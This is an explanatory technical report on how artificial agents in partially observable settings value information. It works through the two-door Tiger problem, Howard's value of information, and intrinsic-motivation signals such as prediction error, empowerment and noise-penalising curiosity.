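# Intrinsic motivation and reward maximisation in artificial agents: combining information gain with divergence from preferred outcomes

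## Background: acting on beliefs when the state is hidden

An artificial agent is a program or machine that receives observations and chooses actions. Designers usually give it a purpose by assigning a numerical reward to what happens and having the agent collect as much reward as it can. Intrinsic motivation is a drive that the agent computes from its own beliefs, model of the world or influence on the world, without using the task's reward. The standard example is a drive to reduce its own uncertainty. Several lines of research combine reward and intrinsic motivation in one formula, under which the agent gathers information while bringing the outcomes it predicts close to a distribution of outcomes it prefers.

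An agent that sees everything has nothing to find out, so the subject starts with agents that do not.

### States, observations and policies

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot that must find its way around a large office building. Its movements sometimes fail or overshoot, and it sometimes mistakes a T-junction for an L-junction. It may be nearly certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh, without knowing which.

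A Markov decision process (MDP) is the version of this problem in which the agent observes the state accurately. At each step, the agent sees the state s, which includes everything in the world that affects what happens next, and picks an action a. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that the world moves to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a) gives the expected immediate reward. Given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't affect what happens next, which is called the Markov property. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every situation the agent may meet. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, either over a set number of steps or over an unlimited future in which a discount factor below 1 shrinks later rewards.

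A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) keeps all of this but hides the state from the agent. The agent instead receives an observation o, which has probability O(s′, a, o) when action a has led to state s′. It still aims to maximise total reward.

The word "policy" has more than one meaning. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) uses it for a fixed sequence of actions, chosen without letting later actions depend on later observations. A clearer name for this is an open-loop plan. Kaelbling and colleagues do not use "policy" in this sense, because a fixed sequence rarely runs as expected when chance affects what happens.

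### Belief and how to update it

A robot that reacted only to its latest observation would do the same thing in all corridors that look alike, so it needs some memory. In a POMDP, that memory is a belief b, a probability distribution over the hidden states, where b(s) is the probability the agent gives to state s. (The term is technical, and Da Costa and colleagues state explicitly that they do not mean beliefs in the everyday sense.) A correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic for the past, which means the agent could learn nothing more about the present state from its past actions and observations.

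After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum on the right gives the predicted belief by moving the old belief forward through the transition function. The factor O then weights each predicted state by how well it accounts for what the agent observed, and the division makes the probabilities add to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four cells, the third of which is the goal. The other three look identical. The agent starts with probability 1/3 on each of those three and tries to move east, which works with probability 0.9. Otherwise it moves west, and it stays put if a wall is in the way. The prediction step gives the four cells probabilities of 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The agent then does not see the goal, which rules out the third cell, and rescaling the rest gives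 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450.

Because the agent does not know the state, it has to value an action by averaging R(s, a) over its belief. If the model is right, this average is the true expected reward. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman explain in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* that the agent cannot gain reward merely by deluding itself that it is in a good state, because the model and Bayes' rule determine what it believes.

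### Two doors and a tiger

The same paper contains a small problem, now known as Tiger, that has become a standard test. An agent stands in front of two closed doors. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and a prize is behind the other. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which gives −1 each time and indicates the tiger's door correctly with probability 0.85.

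Cassandra and colleagues let the game continue after the agent opens a door, with the tiger placed at random again. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, keep the same rewards and listening accuracy but end the episode when the agent opens the first door. The rest of this report uses that shorter version as its running example. The agent can listen as many times as it chooses, losing some reward each time, before it opens a door.

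In POMDP terms there are two states (tiger left, tiger right), three actions (listen, open left, open right) and two reports (heard left, heard right). Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged and only the weighting remains. If the first report is "left", the weight on tiger-left is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 and the weight on tiger-right is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. Dividing the tiger-left weight by the sum of the two, 0.5, gives a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left.

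Suppose the agent listens again and the second report matches the first. The weights are now 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and the belief rises to 0.7225 ÷ 0.745, or about 0.970. If the second report differs, both weights are 0.1275, so the belief returns to 0.5 and the agent has lost two points.

An agent that kept only its best guess would lose the probability that the guess is right, which matters most for deciding whether to open a door. The most likely state is the same whether its probability is 0.85 or 0.970, but the chance of opening the wrong door is 15% in the first case and 3% in the second, and that mistake carries a penalty of 100.

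### Measuring information in nats

How much did the agent learn from that first listen? The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a distribution p is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is zero when one possibility has probability 1, and largest when all are equally likely. The base of the logarithm sets the unit. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, used "bits" for base 2 and "natural units", now called nats, for base e. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.693 nats. The agent in front of the doors therefore starts with 0.693 nats of uncertainty. At a belief of 0.85 it has 0.423 nats left, and at 0.970 it has 0.135.

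A second quantity compares two distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q is the expected log ratio of the two, with the expectation taken under p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) ÷ q(x)]

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are equal. It is also not symmetric. With p = (0.85, 0.15) and q = (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.270 nats; with the two swapped, it is 0.337 nats.

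Information gain is the expected KL divergence between the belief after an observation and the belief before it, with the later belief in first place:

information gain = E[D(belief after ‖ belief before)] = H(belief before) − E[H(belief after)]

The expectation is over the observations the agent might receive, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. The two forms are equal because the possible later beliefs, averaged with those weights, equal the earlier belief. On the first listen, either report leaves the agent 85% sure of one side, so the gain is 0.693 − 0.423 = 0.270 nats. When an action also changes the state, "before" has to mean the predicted belief, after the action and before the observation. Otherwise the formula would mix what the agent learned from the observation with the effect of the change in state.

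The second listen is more instructive, because its two possible reports have very different effects. Suppose the first report was "left":

| Second report | Probability | New belief in tiger-left | Fall in entropy (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.745 | 0.970 | 0.287 | 0.079 |
| Right | 0.255 | 0.500 | −0.270 | 0.337 |
| Average | | | 0.145 | 0.145 |

A contradicting report makes the agent less certain, so entropy goes up. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the statistics of choosing experiments, notes that observation reduces entropy on average but not on every occasion. The KL column records how far the belief moved in any direction, and the contradicting report moved it furthest. An agent rewarded for the fall in entropy and one rewarded for the KL divergence would thus receive different amounts after any particular report, but they expect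 the same amount beforehand and so would plan alike. The table also shows diminishing returns, from 0.270 nats for the first listen to 0.145 for the second.

Information gain has a third form, mutual information, which measures how far two variables are from being independent:

I(S; O) = Σ p(s, o) log [p(s, o) ÷ (p(s) p(o))]

Here S is the hidden state and O is the observation. Mutual information is symmetric in S and O, so the agent can calculate either how much an observation would reduce uncertainty about the state or how much knowing the state would reduce uncertainty about the observation. The latter is the entropy of the predicted observations minus the noise that would remain even if the agent knew the state. For the second listen, the predicted reports have entropy 0.568 nats and the noise is 0.423 nats, which again gives 0.145 nats. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026)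 points out that the two calculations agree for Shannon's measure but need not agree for more general measures of information.

Computing information gain from the observation's side also shows why unpredictability alone does not produce it. If the agent heard correctly only half the time, each report would be as unpredictable as a coin toss, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. All of that entropy would be noise, so the information gain would be zero.

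### Hidden states and unknown rules

So far the agent has known how its world works, including that listening is right 85% of the time, but not where the tiger is. Real agents are often unsure of the rules as well. Da Costa and colleagues split information gain into a part about hidden states, which they call salience, and a part about the model's parameters, which they call novelty. Plainer names are state information gain and parameter information gain. Cooper and Velasquez consider only uncertainty about the state under a known model, and leave unknown dynamics to a different literature.

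A small change to the two-door problem separates information about the state (where the tiger is) from information about the rules (how accurate the agent's hearing is). Suppose the agent doesn't know whether its hearing is right 85% of the time or is useless, at 50%, and gives each possibility equal odds. The first report gives it some information about the tiger but none about its hearing, since "left" and "right" are equally likely on both hypotheses. It can learn about its hearing only once it has a second report. Two reports agree with probability 0.745 if the hearing is good and 0.5 if it is useless, so agreement raises the probability of good hearing from 0.5 to about 0.6. On average, a pair of reports carries about 0.032 nats about the hearing, far less than a single report from good hearing carries about the tiger. But the smaller gain may be worth more, because the tiger's position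 is of no use once the episode ends, whereas the quality of the agent's hearing will matter in every later episode.

### What 0.270 nats are worth

The first listen reduces reward by 1 unit and yields 0.270 nats of information. Should the agent value this information only for the reward it leads to, or also for its own sake?

The POMDP as Kaelbling and colleagues define it contains only the first kind of value. It judges both actions that change the world and actions that gather information by the total reward that follows. Listening is worth the lost reward if and only if it leads to a better choice of door. Statistics has an older tradition in which information is the goal. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed expected information gain as a way to choose between experiments whose purpose was "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge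 about the world".

In the Tiger problem the two views are easy to confuse, because the only thing the agent can learn also determines the reward. They lead to different behaviour when the agent can also learn something irrelevant to the reward. Suppose it can give up a small amount of reward to find out how a fair coin landed in another room. The result provides 0.693 nats of information, more than two and a half times what a listen provides, but is unrelated to what is behind either door. An agent that values information only as a means to reward will not make this exchange, but one that values information in itself may well do so. How much reward it will give up depends on an exchange rate between nats and reward, which the definition of a POMDP does not specify.

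Several of the formulas that value both information and preferred outcomes come from active inference, a research programme that Da Costa and colleagues present as a single account of perception, learning and action in biological and artificial agents. On this account, an agent fits its model to past observations by minimising variational free energy. It chooses actions by minimising expected free energy, which reflects both its preferred outcomes and the information it expects to gain.

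## Reward maximisation: information as a means

The reward in a POMDP has no term for information, but the agent that collects the most reward from the two doors still listens about four times before it opens one. Treating the agent's belief as the state shows why it listens.

### Planning over beliefs

Because the belief is a sufficient statistic for the past, the agent can plan as if the belief were the state. Kaelbling and colleagues call the resulting problem a belief MDP. Its actions are those of the original problem, and its states are probability distributions over the original states. The agent knows its own belief, so no part of the state is hidden. Given the current belief and action, only the next observation is random, and the agent uses Bayes' rule to compute the next belief from it.

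Let V(b) be the highest expected total reward that the agent can collect from belief b onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) ]

Here b′ is the belief that follows action a and observation o, and γ is the discount factor, which is 1 in the two-door example. The first sum is the immediate reward the agent expects. The second is the average value of the beliefs it may hold next, and it is zero when the action ends the episode. A policy that takes the maximising action at every belief is Bayes-optimal.

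V appears on both sides of the equation, so the agent has to solve for it. When the number of steps is fixed, the agent can work backwards. It finds the best last action for every situation, uses the values of those actions to choose the second-to-last action, and repeats this until it reaches the present. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, prove that when the state is visible and the transition probabilities are known, this backward induction produces all the optimal policies and no others. The same procedure works on beliefs, because only finitely many beliefs can arise from a given starting belief in a finite number of steps.

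The equation does not separate actions that gather information from actions that are useful in other ways. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that, in general, every action has both kinds of effect. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions loses time, while one that keeps driving may crash and learn that it was in a dead end.

### Why an observation is worth anything

Information can be valuable in this problem even though listening does not change, on average, the expected reward of opening a given door. That reward is linear in the belief. If b is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10b − 100(1 − b), or 110b − 100. The possible later beliefs also average out to the earlier one, as 0.85 and 0.15 average to 0.5 on the first listen.

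An agent that has already committed to the right-hand door expects −6.5 if it hears "left" and −83.5 if it hears "right". The average is −45, the same as it expected without listening.

The report is valuable because the agent maximises over actions after receiving it. The agent opens the right-hand door after "left" and the left-hand door after "right", and it expects −6.5 in both cases. The report raises its expected reward by 38.5, and obtaining the report incurs a penalty of 1.

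The value of each door is a straight line when plotted against b, and the two lines cross at −45 in the middle. An agent that picks the better door gets the higher of the two lines at each point, so its expected reward is lowest in the middle and rises towards either side. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the same holds for longer plans. Each plan, including its instructions for every possible observation, has a value that is linear in the belief, and over any fixed number of steps V is the highest of these lines at each point. V is therefore convex, which means its value at the average of several beliefs is never more than the average of its values at those beliefs. An observation splits one belief into several with the same average, so a free observation cannot lower expected reward. It raises expected reward only if some report would change what the agent does next.

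The second listen shows how strict that condition is. Suppose the agent has heard "left" once and must open a door straight after the next report. A second "left" raises its belief to 0.970 and makes the right-hand door worth 6.68. A "right" returns the belief to 0.5, where both doors are worth −45. The average is 0.745 × 6.68 − 0.255 × 45 = −6.5, the same as the expected reward for opening the right-hand door without listening again. Neither report can make the left-hand door the better choice, so the second listen's 0.145 nats of information are worth nothing here. The first listen's 0.270 nats were worth 38.5, so no fixed value per nat can account for both listens.

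### Howard's value of information

The usual definition of the value of information comes from Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Howard objected to using Shannon's measure for decisions because it depends only on probabilities. By that measure, losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally likely.

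Howard instead imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an uncertain quantity. The value of clairvoyance is the expected reward of an agent that will learn the quantity before it chooses, minus the expected reward of one that must choose without knowing it. No real experiment on that quantity can be worth more than this, so an agent should not give up more reward than this to run one.

His example is a company bidding for a contract. Its own cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest competing bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. Without further information, its best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own cost would add 1/96 to that profit, and knowing the competing bid would add 27/96, yet a report of either number to the nearest hundredth of its range carries the same 4.6 nats. Knowing the competing bid is worth much more because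 it lets the company decide whether to win the contract, whereas knowing its own cost only helps it avoid unprofitable bids.

Knowing both numbers is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, because the company then never takes the contract at a loss. An agent that values pieces of information one at a time can therefore undervalue a combination of them. The second listen, for example, was worth nothing only because no third was allowed.

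A real observation is usually less reliable than a clairvoyant. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, uses an extension of Howard's definition to imperfect observations:

value of an observation = Σₒ Pr(o) maxₐ R(b′, a) − maxₐ R(b, a)

R(b, a) is the average reward of action a at belief b. The first listen raises the average reward of opening a door from −45 to −6.5, a gain of 38.5. Knowing for certain which door hides the tiger would raise it to 10, a gain of 55.

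### The best way to play the two doors

In the full problem, the agent may listen as often as it likes. A "left" report and a "right" report cancel, so its belief depends only on the lead, meaning how many more reports have named one side than the other. At a lead of k, the probability P that the favoured side really has the tiger is

P = 0.85ᵏ ÷ (0.85ᵏ + 0.15ᵏ)

An agent that listens until the lead reaches k and then opens the other door can expect 110P − 100 from the door, minus 1 for each listen. Each listen moves the lead towards the tiger's true side by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 on average. When the agent stops, the lead is k towards the true side with probability P and k towards the wrong side with probability 1 − P, which averages k(2P − 1) towards the true side. The expected number of listens is therefore k(2P − 1) ÷ 0.7.

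With k = 3, P is 0.614125 ÷ 0.6175 = 0.9945. The expected number of listens is 3 × 0.989 ÷ 0.7 = 4.24, and the expected total is 109.40 − 100 − 4.24 = 5.16. The other rules work out as follows:

| Lead at which the agent opens a door | Chance of the safe door | Expected listens | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (opens at once) | 50% | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 2.68 | 3.99 |
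| 3 | 99.5% | 4.24 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 5.70 | 4.19 |

Waiting for a lead of 3 instead of 2 adds 2.72 to the expected reward from the door and takes 1.55 more listens. Waiting for a lead of 4 adds only 0.49 more and takes another 1.46 listens.

Howard's ceiling shows that no cleverer rule does better. At a lead of 3, opening the door is worth 9.40, and a clairvoyant could raise that only to 10. Even certainty would be worth 0.60 at this point, which is less than the cost of one listen, so the agent should stop. Below that lead it should keep listening. At a lead of 2, opening is worth 6.68. Listening leads either to a lead of 3, worth 9.40, or back to a lead of 1, worth 6.16 if the agent continues with the same rule:

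−1 + 0.829 × 9.40 + 0.171 × 6.16 = 7.84

At a lead of 0, the expected reward is 5.16 for listening and −45 for opening a door. At a lead of 1, it is 6.16 for listening and −6.5 for opening a door. The Bayes-optimal agent stops listening at a lead of 3, with 0.034 nats of uncertainty left, because listening further would lower its expected reward.

Kaelbling and colleagues reach a different answer for the original game, in which the tiger moves and play continues after a door opens. They discount later rewards, and their best policy stops listening at a lead of 2. Each extra listen in that game also delays the next prize. Without discounting, an agent that stops at a lead of 2 earns about 1.08 per step, counting the opening as a step, and one that waits for a lead of 3 earns about 0.98. When they reduce the accuracy of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the required lead rises to 5. At either accuracy,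 an agent can follow the finished policy by keeping count of the lead, without calculating probabilities.

### Where exact planning becomes impractical

The two-door problem took only a few lines to solve because a single number describes each belief the agent can reach. Beliefs in most problems can't be described so compactly. With three actions and two possible reports, there are 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and more than 14 million four-step plans. Many are never the best choice at any belief, and in the original game Kaelbling and colleagues needed only five of the 27 two-step plans. Even so, their exact algorithm became impractical above roughly 15 states and 15 observations. Faster computers and better pruning have raised that limit, but exact planning over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, so a method that is fast on every large problem is unlikely to exist.

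Agents often save computation by looking only a few steps ahead and planning again after each observation, but this can make them undervalue information. Suppose the agent in front of the doors counts only the reward of its next step. It listens at first because listening gives −1 and opening a door gives an expected −45, and it would do so even if listening told it nothing. At a lead of 2 it opens the door. If it looks two steps ahead, it still opens at a lead of 2, since it values opening at 6.68 and listening at 6.62. If it looks three steps ahead, it counts enough of the recovery from a contradicting report to value listening at 7.43, so it waits for a lead of 3. The shorter horizons reduce its expected total from 5.16 to 3.99. If a useful sign is twenty steps away and the reward is another twenty beyond it, an agent with a short horizon may have no reason to go and read the sign.

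Another approximation, known as QMDP, calculates what each action would be worth if the agent could see the state, then averages those values over the belief. Wei notes that this assumes the next step will reveal the state, so the agent never acts to gather information. In the two-door problem, QMDP values listening at −1 + 10 = 9, so the agent listens until a door is worth more than 9, which first happens at a lead of 3. This policy is optimal, even though QMDP gives no value to the information from listening. If the agent could also wait for −0.5 and hear nothing, QMDP would value waiting at 9.5 and the agent would wait forever.

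### Planning when the rules are unknown

Everything so far assumes that the agent already knows the rules. Kaelbling and colleagues' method doesn't include learning a model, but they mention two ways to add it. The agent could learn the model first and then plan with it, or it could combine learning and planning. Only the combined approach lets the agent weigh what it would learn about the rules from an action against the reward it would give up.

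Bayes-adaptive planning is the Bayesian form of that combination. The agent treats each unknown rule as a part of the hidden state that never changes, then solves the same Bellman equation over beliefs about both the rules and the rest of the state. Wei describes the bandit problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, as a POMDP whose only hidden state is the set of unknown parameters.

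The agent that gave equal odds to good and useless hearing has four hidden states to consider, since either kind of hearing can go with either position of the tiger. The lead no longer determines its belief. After two "left" reports, the agent gives probability 0.78 to the tiger being on the left. After three "left" reports and one "right", the lead is also 2, but the probability is only 0.70, because the disagreement makes the agent less confident that its hearing is good (0.43 rather than 0.60). It needs four "left" reports in a row to reach 0.90, whereas an agent sure of its hearing reaches 0.97 after two.

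A Bayes-adaptive agent allows for all of this in advance. If it expects to face many pairs of doors, it may listen longer in the first episode than that episode alone would justify. But its planning problem is much larger, because each unknown quantity enlarges the space of beliefs. The benefit of learning a rule may also be spread over the agent's whole lifetime, so a short planning horizon would leave out the later benefits.

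### Do reward maximisers explore?

The Bayes-optimal agent explores even though its reward contains no information term, which contradicts the claim, sometimes made by critics, that reward maximisers do not explore. In front of the two doors, the agent gives up 4.24 of reward on average to listen, and this brings its expected total to 5.16. Wei makes the same point in general terms and cites work on Bayes-adaptive and meta-reinforcement learning as showing that such policies explore in a structured way.

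The claim does describe an agent that plans without allowing for its own future observations. If such an agent must open a door at some point, no open-loop plan can earn more than −45, because listening only lowers the reward when the agent cannot act on the result. Wei defines the value of information over many steps as the difference in value between planning that allows for future observations and planning that does not, and proves that it is never negative. Here it is 50.16, whereas knowing the right door in advance would be worth 55. Of the 4.84 difference, 4.24 comes from listening and 0.60 from the remaining chance of opening the wrong door.

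The claim also holds if "explore" means to seek information that is irrelevant to reward, such as how the coin in the other room landed. Ignoring the coin is a fault only if the designer's reward or model leaves out something the agent will later need. For example, if a task that nobody specified turns out to depend on the coin, the agent will not know how it landed.

When the full calculation is impractical, designers often add some exploration back by hand. Wei describes a family of "dual-mode" methods that switch between two rules according to how uncertain the agent is. When its belief is sharp enough, the agent acts on the values that actions would have if it could see the state. When its belief is too spread out, it chooses the action expected to leave the least entropy after the next observation, without calculating how much reward that information will bring.

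## Intrinsic motivation: information and influence as ends

The Bayes-optimal agent never gives up reward to learn something that won't help it earn more, such as how a coin landed in another room. Some designers want an agent that might, because they have not yet chosen its task or because the agent would rarely encounter the task's reward. They give the agent an intrinsic reward, which it computes for itself. Psychologists use "intrinsic motivation" for the tendency of people and animals to explore and learn without being rewarded by others. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, applies the term to machines whose motivation comes from how they are built rather than from learned associations between actions and rewards.

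### Signals based on surprise and learning

The simplest signal is prediction error. The agent has a model that predicts its next observation o′, and its reward is larger the less probable the model thought that observation was:

prediction error = −log p(o′ | everything seen and done so far)

Many programs instead use the squared difference between the predicted and the actual observation. Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains one neural network to predict the output of another, which is fixed and has random weights. The predictions are poor when the observation is unfamiliar.

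Novelty can also come from counting. If N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, a common bonus is

novelty = 1 ÷ √N(s, a)

In a large world the same state seldom recurs, so Bellemare and colleagues (2016) derived a "pseudocount" from a model of how probable each state is. They also showed that information gain is at most 1 divided by the pseudocount. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) relies on that result to use counts as an easily computed substitute for information gain.

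Learning progress answers an objection that Jürgen Schmidhuber made to prediction error. A large error is a poor guide if the agent cannot reduce it, and in a noisy place it often can't. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024), in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, trace the objection to his 2010 review of curiosity and to a 2007 typology by Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan. One alternative is to reward the improvement in the agent's predictions:

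learning progress = average error a while ago − average error now

The remaining signals in this family are the two kinds of information gain. Listening for the tiger brings state information gain, 0.270 nats of it the first time. Parameter information gain concerns the unknown rules of the world, written θ:

I(θ; S′) = H(S′) − E[H(S′ | θ)]

The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the next state S′, and the second is the uncertainty it expects would remain if it knew the rules. The difference is the uncertainty that learning the rules can remove.

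An agent whose model is a large neural network cannot compute information gain exactly. VIME, a method from 2016, approximates it by keeping a probability distribution over the network's weights and measuring how far an experience moves that distribution. Kawahara and colleagues (2022) used a similar method, but Tinker and colleagues point out that it gives one value for a whole batch of experiences, and that separating each experience's contribution takes a lot of computation. An approach that requires less computation is to train several models at once and reward the agent for going where they disagree.

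### Influence: empowerment

Empowerment measures what the agent could bring about. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005, and Kiefer gives the definition as

empowerment = max over p(A) of I(A; O)

Here A is a sequence of actions and O is the observation at a later time. The world fixes the probability of each observation given each action sequence, and the maximum is over every way of choosing the actions. This maximum is the capacity of the channel from actions to observations, which is the most information a later observation could give about the agent's actions. It is high when the agent can reach many different observations and reliably choose among them.

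The two doors show how empowerment depends on knowledge. Suppose the agent sees what is behind a door when it opens it. At a belief of 0.5, either door gives the tiger or the prize with equal probability, so the agent can choose only between hearing a report and seeing what is behind a door. Its empowerment over the next step is log 2, or 0.693 nats. If it knew where the tiger was, it could choose among a report, the tiger and the prize, and its empowerment would be log 3, or 1.099 nats. After one report, at a belief of 0.85, its empowerment is 0.837 nats. Listening therefore increases empowerment on average. Opening a door ends the episode and reduces empowerment to zero, so an agent that maximised only its empowerment would never open one.

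A situation can easily offer information without influence, or the reverse. The coin in the other room offers 0.693 nats of information but no influence, because nothing the agent does affects how it landed. With a light switch it fully understands, the agent has 0.693 nats of influence and gains no information by using it.

### A screen of pure noise

The noisy television is a screen that shows a black or a white frame at each step, each with probability 1/2, whatever the agent does. An agent that watches it forever will learn almost nothing, so a good curiosity signal should let the agent lose interest.

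The table's figures are for an agent that initially considers every probability of a white screen, from 0 to 1, equally likely. All figures are in nats except the count bonus, which is a plain number.

| Signal | First frame | After 100 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Novelty by counts | 1 | 0.14 |
| Learning progress | about 0 | about 0 |
| State information gain | 0 | 0 |
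| Parameter information gain | 0.193 | 0.005 |
| Empowerment | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error earns reward for as long as it watches the screen, because each frame is as hard to predict as the last.

Parameter information gain fades because the agent can learn how often the screen is white but not which frame comes next. Before the first frame, its total uncertainty is 0.693 nats. It expects that 0.5 nats would remain even if it knew the true probability of white, so it expects to learn 0.193 nats about that probability from the frame. After 100 frames, half of them white, it attributes 0.688 of the 0.693 nats to noise and only 0.005 to not knowing the probability. Over the first 1,000 frames, the agent receives about 693 nats of reward from prediction error but only about 3 from parameter information gain. The reward from the disagreement method also tends to fade, because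 models that fit the same noise converge on the same average prediction.

Two of the other rows depend on how the designer describes the world. A screen with 64 black or white pixels has 2⁶⁴ possible frames, so the agent will practically never see the same one twice. If it counts whole frames, its novelty bonus stays at 1. It can avoid this by counting something else, such as its own position.

State information gain is zero only if the frame carries no information about the hidden state. If the agent's model treats the frame as part of the state, each frame resolves 0.693 nats of uncertainty about the state, and the agent is drawn to the frames as strongly as it would be if it were rewarded for prediction error. Furutanpey and Dustdar leave state information gain out of their signal, noting that when the agent sees the full state, this term equals the entropy of the predicted state and is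 not zero.

Even an agent that seeks parameter information gain can watch noise for a long time if the noise has many unknown parameters. With a separate unknown probability for each of the 64 pixels, the first frame would yield 64 times as much information, about 12 nats.

### Mazes with flickering walls

Tinker and colleagues compared prediction error with state information gain in simulated mazes. Their agent saw an 8-by-8-pixel image and chose a direction and speed. In one maze, a nearby exit gave a reward of 1, while a farther exit behind an obstacle gave 0 or 10 with equal probability. An agent that settles for the nearby exit never learns that the other gives 5 on average. In half the runs, the walls near the worse exit changed to random colours at every step.

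One group of agents received prediction error as a bonus. Another received what the paper calls hidden state curiosity, which is the KL divergence between the agent's distribution over internal variables after an observation and its distribution before:

hidden state curiosity = D(q(z | o) ‖ p(z))

The internal variables z belong to a neural network that learns to predict the next image. The present colours of a flickering wall don't help predict its next colours, so recording them in z would do little to improve the network's predictions, and seeing them should change z very little.

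The researchers trained 360 agents of each type. Flickering walls made agents with prediction error curiosity significantly less likely to finish at the better exit, and some circled in front of the walls. The walls did not measurably harm agents with hidden state curiosity. The same pattern appeared in a second series of mazes that grew larger during training. In both series, the most successful agents combined curiosity with a bonus for varied actions, and agents with neither did worst.

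This is good evidence that the choice of signal matters when there is noise. The extent of the protection is less clear, because it depends on the network leaving the noise out of its internal variables. Tinker and colleagues say that future work should examine how the weights in their training objective and the sizes of the observations affect whether it does. They found their settings through extensive trial and error.

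### Subtracting the noise

Parameter information gain leaves an experienced agent indifferent to the noisy screen. Once it knows how often the screen is white, it has no reason to watch and no reason to leave. Furutanpey and Dustdar proposed in July 2026 that the agent should actively prefer predictable places after it has learned what it can. They assume that the agent sees the full state and has no task reward, and they score each action by

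U(s, a) = I(θ; S′ | s, a) − λ E[H(S′ | s, a, θ)]

The second term is the transition entropy, the randomness in the next state that would remain if the agent knew the rules. The weight λ is 0.5 in the experiments. The paper describes this penalty as an original addition to the usual active inference formulas.

A constant screen always shows the same colour, but the agent does not yet know which. At first, it is as unpredictable as the noisy screen. Its first frame scores 0.693, because the agent's uncertainty comes entirely from not knowing the colour, and later frames score 0. The noisy screen's first frame scores 0.193 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.057, and later frames approach −0.347. The agent therefore looks once at the constant screen and avoids the noisy one from the start. This may be too cautious, because the agent could still learn 0.193 nats from the noisy screen's first frame, yet it prefers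 a familiar blank wall, which scores 0.

The PRIME program approximates U by replacing the parameter information gain with a count-based bonus and the transition entropy with the variance of the next state's features. It removes the penalty when unfamiliar states lie a few steps ahead. It also holds the reward formula fixed for 1,000 steps at a time, because an intrinsic reward normally shifts as the agent learns, and learning algorithms work better with a stable target.

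PRIME was tested on two 10-by-10 grids, with 15 runs of each method. In Butterflies, the agent can catch six butterflies that move at random. In Maze, only the agent moves, and there is one exit. The agents trained on intrinsic reward received no reward for catching butterflies or finding the exit. The maze column shows the best success rate over any 20 consecutive episodes, averaged over the runs.

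| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 2.29 | 0% |
| Rewarding familiar states (SMIRL) | 2.71 | 1% |
| Disagreement among models | 1.72 | 100% |
| Random network distillation | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Trained on the task's own reward | 4.11 | 93% |

SMIRL, which rewards the agent for reaching states it already finds probable, does nothing useful in Maze because staying still is perfectly predictable. Disagreement does worse than a random walk with the butterflies. PRIME does reasonably well in both, but so does random network distillation, which uses prediction error and does better than PRIME in Maze. PRIME's margin with the butterflies is also modest, given that an agent that goes to the centre of the grid and waits catches 2.45.

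PRIME's success in reaching the Maze exit fell to about 4% of episodes by the end of training, and the other intrinsic methods collapsed as well. Furutanpey and Dustdar expected this, since an agent that knows the maze gains nothing by going to the exit again. They suggest saving the agent at its peak and then training it on a task.

Neither grid tests whether the penalty protects an agent from noise. PRIME's count excludes the butterflies' positions by design, and the butterflies disappear as the agent catches them, so no lasting source of noise remains. Furutanpey and Dustdar acknowledge this and leave the test to later work, so for now the case for the penalty is based on the formula.

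### Variety under constraint

Kiefer argues that several intrinsic drives have a common form, in which the agent seeks as much variety as possible within some constraint. He measures variety by entropy. Empowerment fits this description most directly, because the mutual information in its definition can be written as

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

The first term rewards a wide range of observations. The second penalises observations that vary even when the action stays the same, so the agent is rewarded only for variety it controls. The noisy screen's entropy appears in both terms and cancels out, so it adds no net reward.

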